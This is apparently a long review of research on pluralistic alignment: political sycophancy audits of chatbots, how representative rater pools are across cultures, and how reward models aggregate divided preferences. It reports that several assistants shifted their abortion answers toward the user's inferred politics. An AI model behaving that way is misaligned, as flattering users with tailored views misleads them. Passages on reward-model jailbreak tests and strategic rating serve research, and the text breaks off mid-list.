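Chatbots can often draw on earlier messages when they answer a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations with scripted users. Each user revealed a political position over several messages, then asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored any view the assistant gave from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

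Timoneda uses "refusal" for any reply in which the assistant gives no view of its own, even if it describes both sides at length. Most of these replies would count as balanced answers or disclaimers in PARETO or PRISM. The table shows the four assistants that changed their answers most clearly. The last two columns give the lowest and highest average scores among users with different positions.

| Assistant | Gave a view on abortion | Lowest average | Highest average |
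|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% of answers | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

In each case, the answers moved towards the user's own position. DeepSeek told strongly conservative users that abortion should be illegal and told most others that it should be legal. GPT agreed with strong liberals but offered strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma, a Google model, never gave a view. Claude gave one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never to anyone else. The views it gave were moderate on average.

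PARETO's scores suggest how training could produce this. All six assistants could correctly place users on a scale from conservative to liberal. If the raters of a conversation share the user's politics, an answer that agrees will get about 0.06 more approval than a balanced one. Training that rewards approval would then teach assistants to give balanced answers when they don't know a user's views and to agree with users whose views are clear. This could happen even if no rater wanted a chatbot that changes its views to suit its audience, because each rater would see only one conversation.

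Timoneda says this tendency to agree with users, known as sycophancy, likely results from training on human preferences. The audit can't confirm this, because outsiders see only the finished assistants, and companies also write rules for political topics. The tendency to agree wasn't the only influence on the answers. All six assistants followed the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but four of them gave nearly the same answer to everyone on climate change. Grok even argued against strongly liberal users while they were still explaining their views on abortion.

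Maximum equal approval would discourage an assistant from mirroring its users, because people on the other side would rate the same answer. If an opponent of affirmative action asks why it isn't racist, an answer that agrees with them will please other opponents but lose supporters' approval. This works only if developers show such conversations to both sides. Ratings from the users themselves, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, would encourage mirroring again.

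### Feeling represented

An answer can include someone's view without that person approving of it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Some of the 60 questions came from PRISM and others from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

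Participants wrote down their own views and voted on one another's statements, and software grouped the people who voted alike, so the researchers did not decide in advance what the sides were. A group counted as represented if its members' ratings averaged at least 4. Each model's score was the share of groups it represented, averaged over the questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so on a typical question most groups did not feel represented.

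Participants fell into six groups on gun control. The largest, about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws, and another group of about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that satisfied only those two groups would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would raise the score to about 0.66. PARETO divides the same public into two sides, so its balanced answer could please both sides on average and still leave out some of the smaller groups.

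The models didn't just side with the majority either. On the weighted score, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

They also compared their scores with the earlier ratings of slant, and found that models representing more groups tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, and a correlation that large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. The idea is still reasonable, because a vague answer can seem neutral by giving people nothing to object to, without expressing anyone's view.

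A chatbot that tries to represent everyone could also end up pleasing fewer people. Adding a paragraph for another group can help that group feel represented without removing anyone else's view. Yet in PARETO, the balanced answer seems to have lost much of its approval among conservatives because it included a paragraph supporting legal abortion.

### Is equal approval a good standard?

Few of PARETO's participants complained of false balance, which some critics say balanced answers create by treating a weak position as the equal of a strong one. About 4% of the roughly 3,700 readings of balanced answers led to very low scores, and 10% of the comments in that group, or around 15, mentioned false balance. About 45% of the same group called the balanced answer one-sided, although it gave each side the same space. Stray and colleagues expected something like this from research on news, in which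 people with strong views often see even-handed coverage as hostile to their side.

Both sides can approve of a wrong answer, so the lack of complaints doesn't resolve the objection. Hall, whose data support neutral answers, says that neutrality is not the same as truth. His example is a Google chatbot that in 2024 would not say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes had. Hall thinks a chatbot should say so when the evidence is overwhelming.

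Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The two are hard to separate. One of their questions about universal basic income is whether unskilled people would get the same pay as skilled ones. They wouldn't, because a skilled worker would receive the payment on top of a wage. A good answer should correct this misunderstanding before discussing values, and people who oppose the policy may like the answer less as a result.

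Their second reply is that the two sides will check each other. If an answer misleads readers in favour of one side, people on the other side will object, and its approval will become less equal. This should catch some errors, and Stray and colleagues point to research in which partisan motives helped people check facts. But the method penalises any statement that one side dislikes, whether or not it is true. For example, an answer about a carbon tax might score 0.68 with opponents and 0.69 with supporters. If adding a sentence saying that humans are warming the planet lowered opponents' approval to 0.60 and left supporters' approval unchanged, the answer would rank higher without that true sentence.

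People may also fail to notice when an answer misleads them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports that AI fact-checkers changed people's trust in headlines even when the verdict was wrong. Eder and colleagues found that participants rated the assistant that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to the one that disagreed. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, since people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. Still, persuasiveness ratings poorly predicted whose opinions changed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that future research is needed to determine whether equal approval leads to accurate answers.

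Another objection is that treating two sides equally can favour whichever is already more powerful. Hall makes a related point to Harrison, that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. Stray and colleagues respond that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. But this favours any small group, including wealthy people who oppose a wealth tax. Their stronger responses are that people disagree about which side has the power, and that a chatbot that openly favoured one side would probably lose the trust of the other.

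Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should get one. With two sides, only a group with at least half the population is guaranteed a place. The 5% with a mixed view on gun control would be guaranteed one only if the answer had room for 20 sides, far more than a chatbot could fit into 150 words.

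## Do culture and religion change which answers raters accept?

PARETO compares opposing answers to the same question, but all its raters are American, and it groups them by their position on each issue. To test whether culture or religion changes which answers raters accept, researchers would have to show the same opposing answers to people from different countries or faiths. Few studies do anything similar. PRISM recorded raters' religion and country but didn't control how much the answers they saw differed. DICES had raters in both India and the US but asked them about safety. Other studies compare countries using everyday advice or ask people about an imaginary AI.

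### Twenty Malaysians and 107 local questions

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers chose Malaysia because its people differ in ethnicity, language, religion and region, and so might reasonably accept different answers to the same question. Their example is the date of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed only in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so someone from Sabah may well regard 1957 as another country's anniversary. The paper gives no ratings for this question, which is an easier case than abortion because a chatbot can explain both dates without contradicting anyone's beliefs.

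The study itself went like this:

1. The researchers collected about 693,000 snippets of text from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. A language model turned recurring topics into prompts, drawing on invented characters such as an "Indignant Patriot".
2. Three models each wrote one answer to every prompt. One had instructions to agree with the position in the prompt, one to disagree, and one to weigh the dilemma without choosing.
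3. Three of the 20 participants, drawn at random, marked each answer as acceptable or not "in the Malaysian context" and gave a short reason. They could accept all three answers, or none.

| Intended stance | Model | Times accepted, out of 321 | Prompts where most raters accepted it | Prompts where it counted as the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: agree | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 79 | 57 |
| B: disagree | GPT-5-Nano | 220 | 80 | 36 |
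| C: balance | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 193 | 73 | 14 |

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" because a system that keeps only the top answer to each prompt would discard them.

Answer A's lead over C is much larger in the last column than in the others, which may be due to how ties were broken. On 44 prompts, answers tied for first place, and the researchers' definition allows any rule for breaking ties. If ties went to whichever letter came first, A would gain wins and C would lose them.

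Balanced answers did slightly worse than the rest, but the study can't show that Malaysians care less for balance than Americans do. The models often failed to follow their instructions and hedged on sensitive prompts, whichever stance they were supposed to take. Each stance also came from a different model, so raters may have been reacting to Gemini's style.

### How much of the agreement could be chance?

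Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose that they had done this without reading, accepting any answer with a probability of 0.65. The chance of an answer winning at least two of three votes would be

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

and the same sum with 0.72 in place of 0.65 gives the chance that at least two of the three answers manage it, which is a little over 80%. The study found 79%.

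Chua and colleagues checked whether some people accepted answers indiscriminately. People who accepted more answers were no more likely to accept unpopular ones, and for each person, between 71% and 100% of the answers they accepted had majority support. But that majority includes the rater's own vote, so an answer they accept needs only one more vote from the other two raters. Raters who ignored the text would therefore average about 88% on this measure.

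The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, though this doesn't mean they were careless. Any evidence that they were applying different cultural standards therefore has to come from their written reasons.

On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and how private firms communicate. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted practical advice, and two also liked an answer that weighed moral principle against a career. In a third case, raters accepted an answer that read a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, an interpretation that requires local knowledge.

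These answers differ more in approach than in which side they take. A rater can welcome both career advice and a discussion of principle without changing her mind about Gaza, but she would find it harder to accept both "abortion should be legal" and "abortion should be illegal". The research team most often labelled the answers "pluralist", "pragmatist" and "institutionalist", so the participants probably saw few that argued flatly for one side.

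The researchers asked participants their religion but didn't use it to predict ratings. Eight participants were Muslim, five Buddhist, three Christian, two Hindu and one Taoist, and one had none. With random assignment, and if everyone was equally likely to be drawn, about one prompt in five would have had no Muslim rater, even when the prompt was about halal certification or the use of Islamic terms. Chua and colleagues argue that this makes 79% an underestimate, since outsiders may miss what makes an answer valid. It could instead be an overestimate, because people with nothing at stake may accept an answer more readily.

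### Why "acceptable" finds more agreement than "best"

Most preference datasets ask raters to choose between answers, but the Malaysian participants judged each answer separately. The four invented raters from the start show how much this difference matters. Anna and Ben each preferred the answer that gave their own opinion but rated the balanced answer a 3, while Carla and David liked only the balanced answer.

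| Answer | Raters who call it the best | Raters who accept it, if 3 is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Should be legal | 1 | 1 |
| Should be illegal | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | 2 | 4 |

The group looks split when each person has to name a favourite, but everyone in it finds the balanced answer acceptable. Part of the difference arises because each person has only one first choice, so at most one answer can be the majority's favourite, while a majority can accept any number of answers.

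The result also depends on the lowest score each person would accept. If Anna and Ben only accept answers they would score 4 or more, support for the balanced answer falls from four people to two. A yes-or-no question doesn't show this minimum score. It also records the same "yes" for Anna, who puts up with the balanced answer, and Carla, who thinks it is perfect.

Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can create artificial agreement, because some answer always wins. Forced choices can also create artificial disagreement, since three people who would happily accept all three answers may each name a different favourite. The researchers did not also ask participants for a favourite, so nobody can tell how much the acceptability question increased agreement. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that scores and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgements, and that finer scales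 produce more variation than two-way labels. Some of the agreement in Malaysia therefore probably comes from the question format, and people in any other country might agree more if they were asked in the same way.

The wording of the instructions may have raised acceptance further. They asked for participants' personal judgement, but also whether an answer was acceptable in the Malaysian context. A participant who disliked an answer could still have accepted it because she knew many people in Malaysia would.

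### Everyday questions in five countries

A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), does compare countries. It surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, usually in their own language, and picked a favourite from four answers to each. One was a model's default answer, two leaned towards opposite values, and one was balanced.

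Most of the prompts used one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One contrast sets religion, family and authority against reason and individual choice. The other sets economic and physical security against self-expression and tolerance. In the researchers' example of the first contrast, a user says "I'm struggling with a loss", and the chatbot could either mention the support of the user's faith or say that healing takes time.

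These contrasts originally came from questions about topics such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable, and they separate countries well in the World Values Survey. They did not separate the five countries in the chatbot study, where the spread of preferences looked much the same in every country, with most people near the middle and many leaning either way. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Someone who regards God as central to life can still want a secular answer about productivity.

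This evidence is about general taste, with some values mixed in. It doesn't show that Indians and Italians would judge answers about abortion alike.

Some of the spread within countries must also be noise. Each participant's score on a contrast was the average of their choices, with 1 for one pole, 0.5 for balance and 0 for the other. If the two contrasts were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts on each, and perhaps five counted after the researchers excluded choices of the default answer. If people picked at random, their scores would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so roughly a third would fall below 0.32 or above 0.68. This spread would be the same in every country. An earlier, smaller study suggests that the differences are partly real. About 200 people in each country wrote their own ideal answers to some prompts, and the same two contrasts stood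 out in that study.

Raters' choices also depend on which answers the models give them. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on the same prompts in English, and nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of participants scored as high on both kinds of value as the lowest-scoring models. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. A devout rater who wanted an answer that mentioned prayer would usually have had to choose among secular ones, and the dataset would then record a preference for a secular answer.

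The researchers showed that this affects training. For each of PRISM's prompts, they had a language model pick whichever answer better fitted particular values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers hardly moved towards those values. When the researchers used answers that a model had written to "represent diverse values" instead, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in around 70% to 90% of comparisons.

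### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and raters explained 44% of their choices.

Researchers prepared some of the prompts in the Community Alignment dataset in advance, with instructions to leave out politics, hate speech and civil rights. Raters wrote the others after being invited to discuss something that reflected their values, including religion or politics. *PLURAL* (2026), which built its own multi-country dataset of values, used only the rater-written prompts when it drew on Community Alignment for comparison. That left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil.

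The dataset probably contains many answers about God and abortion, but its design limits what they can show about disagreement between raters. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and the prepared prompts were meant to collect several people's views on the same question. But when a Brazilian rater writes her own question about abortion, usually nobody else judges the answers, which is also a problem in PRISM.

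The published breakdown of raters covers political orientation but not religion. Even political orientation is hard to compare across countries. In Italy, 31% of raters said they didn't think of themselves as left or right, compared with 18% in the United States. Raters had to know some English, and 74% of those in India were under 35, so the Indian ratings provide little information about older people who speak only Hindi.

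### Attitudes to an imaginary AI

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found larger cultural differences, but they didn't show participants any chatbot answers. They asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine a future AI for a purpose such as running a home or protecting wildlife, and then to choose between descriptions of what it should be like.

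| The ideal AI... | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

Ge and colleagues link this to ideas about the self. They argue that European Americans tend to see people as separate from their surroundings and in control of them, while Chinese people more often see the two as connected and so find an AI that acts on its own less threatening.

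No item asked about opinions, so the study doesn't show whether Chinese raters would mind less if a chatbot gave its opinion on immigration. They might, since an AI with feelings and autonomy could presumably have opinions too, but a person may want a lively household assistant that stays out of politics. The groups also differed in age and gender. The Chinese participants averaged 32 years old and were 70% male, while the European Americans averaged 40 and were 46% male.

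The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues surveys cover far more countries and also measure attitudes to AI. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that chatbots rank above faith leaders for trust. About 45% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, while 5% felt less certain.

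That last result could come from chatbots agreeing with their users or from chatbots giving them good evidence. It is impossible to tell which without the answers people had read. People can also trust chatbots in general and still want them to say nothing about God.

### How global is a global average?

CIP describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested that claim, and Hadfield works at CIP. Their score compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population:

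score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring signs)

If a population is half Christian and half Muslim but a sample is 80% Christian, each share is off by 0.3 and the score is 0.7. In other words, 30% of the sample belongs in the other group. These are the average scores for Global Dialogues:

| What the sample should match | Score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Religion | 0.81 |
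| Country | 0.60 |
| Religion within each country | 0.50 |

The sample has roughly the right mix of religions overall, but about half of it would have to be swapped for people from other country and religion groups to match the population. An average for Muslims could therefore depend heavily on Muslims from countries where recruiting was easy. Sample size is not the main reason for the mismatch, because a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 would score 0.94 for representativeness.

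Weighting can correct some of this, but it magnifies individual answers from underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 10% of the world but only 1% of a sample of 1,000, each of its ten members has to count ten times, so one odd answer among them noticeably shifts the total. Weighting can't help if nobody from a group took part.

### The missing study of religious raters

None of these studies reports how religious and non-religious raters judge opposing answers about faith, sexuality or abortion. In PRISM, 14 people asked whether God exists, but there is no published comparison of the believers' scores with the others'. PARETO includes opposing answers on abortion, but its published results group raters by their position on abortion law rather than by religion.

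PARETO's design could fill the gap if a future version compared religious and secular people who hold the same position. If a balanced answer lowered approval much more among devout opponents of abortion than among secular ones, that would suggest that faith affects how people want a chatbot to answer, as well as which side they take. The survey would have to ask about belief or worship as well as religious affiliation.

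Such a study would also need about 400 readers in each group it compares. This assumes that approval scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.06, the average amount by which balance lowered approval in PARETO. PRISM has 31 Muslims in total, and *Hidden Consensus* has eight.

### Countries and religions are not blocs

Even a large study could mislead people who take its averages to describe what Muslims or Indians want. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) notes that work on adapting AI to cultures relies mainly on fixed sets of survey answers about values. A developer following this approach might look up a country's average and have the chatbot answer accordingly. The five-country study gives reason to avoid this, because contrasts that separate countries in a values survey did not separate them when people chose between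 everyday answers.

Malaysia shows the same problem within one country. A 2024 poll by the Merdeka Center, which Chua and colleagues cite, asked young people about privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported them, but a chatbot that assumed every young Malay did would still be wrong about more than one in four.

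Groups with very different averages can still overlap a lot. On a five-point scale, Ge and colleagues found that Chinese participants rated a sense of connection with AI 1.2 points more important than European Americans did. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 within the groups. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen European American would value connection more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 22% of the time. Ge and colleagues also say their groups are not uniform, and that some regions of China are more individualistic than others.

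Xu and Jurgens call it an ecological fallacy to draw conclusions about individuals from group averages. They add that demographic traits don't consistently explain how people label text when the task has little social weight, and that adding those traits to a model may improve its predictions only slightly.

Group averages are still useful for checking whether a chatbot serves some groups badly. If Hindu raters approved of every available answer about their religion less than other raters did, the developer would have a reason to look for better answers, even if some Hindus liked the existing ones. But the average wouldn't show what a better answer would contain or what a particular Hindu user wants.

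Sorting people by their position on a contested question, as PARETO does, avoids some of these difficulties. It puts a Muslim and an atheist who agree about abortion in the same group. Stray and colleagues say that their definition of neutrality also works with more than two groups, so it could cover countries where opinion divides three or four ways. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than several conflicting ones, each trusted by a different hostile group. A chatbot that gave every country or religion its own answer on abortion would move towards the second outcome. It would also give people who disagree with their community the view they reject.

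## What is lost when a reward model learns the majority's choice?

A company that gives everyone the same chatbot has to turn divided ratings into one set of rewards. PARETO's average approval scores can show what is lost in doing so. Suppose 60% of a company's raters take the liberal side of an issue and 40% take the conservative side. They compare an answer arguing the liberal case, one arguing the conservative case, and a balanced one.

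| Answer | Liberal raters (60%) | Conservative raters (40%) | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.638 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.686 |
| Conservative | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.584 |

Suppose also that each rater ranks the answers in the order of their side's averages. This is a big simplification. Each PARETO participant read only one answer per issue, so Stray and colleagues never saw anyone choose between two. The liberals' average for their own answer is 0.06 higher than for the balanced one, about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale, so some of them would surely choose the balanced answer. If every conservative also chose it, the liberal answer would need votes from more than five in six liberals to win. The example shows how a vote treats this kind of split, but real Americans might vote differently.

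With these rankings, the liberal answer beats the balanced one by 60 to 40, although its average approval is lower. Choosing it raises liberals' approval by 0.06 and lowers conservatives' by 0.21, but each vote counts the same however much that rater's approval changes. The liberal answer therefore wins the vote when liberals make up more than half of the raters, but it wins on average approval only when they make up more than about 78%. A chatbot has to pass the same 78% threshold before it gains from guessing a user's side.

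The vote records which answer won. These are the facts it can lose, and whether the two usual procedures preserve them:

| Fact | In the example | Do majority labels keep it? | Do pooled comparisons keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the minority | 40% wanted another answer | No | Yes, as a smaller gap between rewards |
| Strength of its dislike | Conservatives lose 0.21, liberals gain 0.06 | No | Only if raters waver when they care little |
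| Who holds which view | The 40% are all conservatives | No | No |
| Issue or manner | A conservative may object to the opinion, or to a chatbot having one | No | No |
| Acceptable second choices | Both sides score the balanced answer near 0.7 | No | Partly |

### How a minority of 40% disappears

If all the raters vote on every pair, the majority labels always rank the liberal answer first, the balanced one second and the conservative one last. The training data is then the same as if every rater had agreed on that order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, wider gaps between the rewards always make these labels more probable, so the formula sets no limit on the gaps, and their size depends on when training stops.

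Few real items get that many votes. With three raters drawn at random, the label follows the larger group with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

so about 35 labels in 100 go the other way. Careless raters could produce the same pattern, and a developer who sees only the labels may well take a political split for noise. Smaller minorities fare worse. A group of 20% decides about 10% of the labels, and a group of 10% decides about 3%.

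Some developers also throw out contested items. Zhang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement. If a developer in the worked example kept only the items on which all three raters agreed, 72% would be discarded, and the liberal answer would win 77% of the rest. The data would look cleaner, but only because the filter had removed most of the minority's votes.

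Pooled comparisons keep the 60–40 split. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about +0.27 for the liberal answer, 0 for the balanced one and −0.27 for the conservative one. These rewards predict that 57% of raters prefer the liberal answer to the balanced one and 63% prefer it to the conservative one. Both figures should be 60%, but the rewards can't match both because, on a single scale, the gap between the liberal and conservative answers must equal the sum of their gaps from the balanced answer.

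The minority can still disappear in the next step, when the rewards shape the chatbot. In the standard method, the ideal result of training is

new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(reward / penalty weight)

where the penalty is the one that keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. Suppose the chatbot starts by giving the three answers equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, it ends up giving the liberal answer 43% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it does so 93% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always takes its side, even though the reward model recorded the split fairly well.

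Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models trained on majority labels with others trained on vote shares, where a three-to-one split counts as 0.75. Majority labels led to larger gaps between rewards and tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. With MultiPref's ratings and a small Llama model, the average squared error on the PPE-P benchmark was 0.295 for majority labels and 0.236 for vote shares. The model trained on majority labels therefore did worse than one that always predicted 50%, which would score 0.25. However, majority labels did slightly better on a second benchmark, RewardBench.

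Even a reward model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by moving the two answers' rewards closer together. In practice the gaps may not shrink much. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, using labels combined across raters. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters had agreed on which was better, and still by 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The same general pattern appeared in models trained on every rater's label, so keeping all the votes did not by itself teach the models which choices were contested.

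### The winner depends on the other answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is the probability that an answer beats another, averaged over the alternatives. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An answer that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher reward, regardless of which answers it beat or how much the raters cared.

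In the worked vote, the liberal answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the balanced one 50% and the conservative one 40%. The liberal answer therefore wins with both pooled comparisons and majority labels. But the result changes if the company adds Grok's default answer, which scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals in PARETO. Both sides like it less than the balanced answer but prefer it to the answer that argues against them.

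| Answer | Average share of wins among three answers | Average share with Grok's default added |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Grok's default | | 0.33 |
| Conservative | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The balanced answer now gets the highest reward because every rater prefers it to Grok's answer, although no rater has changed their mind about the original three. The fitted rewards predict that 55% of raters prefer the balanced answer to the liberal one, but 60% actually chose the liberal one. The liberal answer would still win under majority labels, because it beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

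Three methods of ranking all eight of PARETO's answers produce three different winners. The liberal answer wins under majority labels, Claude's default wins under pooled comparisons (67% of its comparisons, counting ties as half), and the balanced answer has the highest average approval. Some scores are so close that a small change would alter the order, especially those of the Claude and GPT defaults. Still, a company could honestly say that a chatbot trained with any of the three methods was trained on what its raters preferred.

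Borda count also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. When Grok's answer is in the pool, liberals can return their favourite answer to first place by pretending to prefer Grok's answer to the balanced one. The balanced answer's share of wins then falls to 0.47, Grok's rises to 0.53, and the liberal answer leads with 0.60. Paid raters probably don't plan this, since they rarely know which answers a company will compare, but an organised group could.

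The extra answer helps the balanced one by giving it comparisons it can win, but the reward model still has no record that everyone found the balanced answer good enough. If raters accept any answer they score at 0.6 or higher, both sides accept the balanced answer and 40% reject the liberal one. Chua and colleagues found many such acceptable runners-up in Malaysia. Pairwise choices can't identify them, because an answer gets a single loss whether the rater thought it was good but slightly worse than the other or thought it was terrible.

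### Forty people who mind a lot

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem of preference strength with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grants less. The majority get slightly more relevant answers, while poorer students miss information they need to judge whether they can afford college.

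More ratings wouldn't necessarily solve this. The paper proves that if raters choose whichever answer they like more, no method can always recover the order of average approval from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If the numbers in the worked vote were reversed, so that liberals gained 0.21 from the liberal answer and conservatives lost only 0.06, the liberal answer would have the higher average approval, but every rater would vote exactly as before. An algorithm given only the votes has to make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

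Pooling works better when the unrecorded differences add random noise to the scores, with the same distribution for every answer. Under mild conditions, the rewards then rank answers by average approval. That assumption may be reasonable for two summaries of a news article, but it seems wrong for abortion, where raters disagree much more about a one-sided answer than about a balanced one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, allow for raters who waver when they care little. In their model, each rater has a private value for each answer, from 0 to 1, and chooses A over B with probability

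1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to one rater at a time. β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If we use PARETO's approval scores as the values and set β to 10, liberals choose the liberal answer over the balanced one 65% of the time, because their approval scores for the two are close. Conservatives choose it 11% of the time. Together they give it 43% of the votes, so the balanced answer wins.

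The liberal answer wins this contest only if β is above about 26, where conservatives would choose the balanced answer more than 99% of the time. If real raters behave similarly, their inconsistency helps the minority, because the votes of people with weak preferences partly cancel out while people with strong preferences keep voting the same way. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this effect has a limit, because fully predictable choices no longer reveal how strongly anyone feels.

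PARETO can't show how often people would waver between two answers, because nobody compared answers in pairs. But its averages conceal some strong reactions. About 14% of readings of one-sided answers produced very low scores (an average of at most 0.25 across all seven statements), compared with 4% for balanced answers. Roughly half the readers of a one-sided answer disagreed with it. If nearly all the very low scores came from these readers, more than a quarter of them strongly disliked what they read.

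### Who objected, and to what

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model isn't given. A rater's politics is one example. Leaving it out matters because rater pools can lean one way without anyone intending it. The people who signed up for Stray and colleagues' pilot studies leaned liberal. In the main study, the places for liberals and moderates filled within days, so the researchers reopened the survey to conservatives only and raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00.

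A company that recruited the same way but didn't ask about politics could easily get 60% liberals from an evenly divided population. If it had recorded each rater's politics, it could give the conservatives' votes more weight. With anonymous comparisons, it wouldn't know that liberals were overrepresented.

The rater's reason can also be hidden context. When a conservative chooses the balanced answer over the liberal one, the data does not show whether that person is like Ben, who would prefer a conservative answer, or like David, who wants the chatbot to stay out of the argument.

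Written comments are only a partial remedy. Among PARETO participants who gave one-sided answers very low scores, 60% complained that the answer was one-sided and 27% that it argued for a policy instead of analysing it. Both complaints are about how the answer presented the issue, but people seem much less bothered by the same fault when they agree with the answer. Of those who liked a one-sided answer, 14% praised it for a balanced presentation.

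An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can happen when raters choose by different criteria. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Ratings used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
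|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the specialised one, but it scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. Its training data didn't show which criterion each rating was based on, so it had to trade one off against the other. Pooling raters who judge which side is right with raters who judge whether a chatbot should take a side could cause a similar problem, though the experiment did not involve politics.

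### Judgements that majority labels leave out

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out whose judgements disappear from the safety labels in DICES-350. Their tool, the annotator policy model, is a small set of readable rules that imitates a person's or group's labels. They built and used the models as follows:

1. A language model marked which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject.
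2. For each group of raters, defined by age, gender, education or ethnicity, the researchers took the label that most of its members chose.
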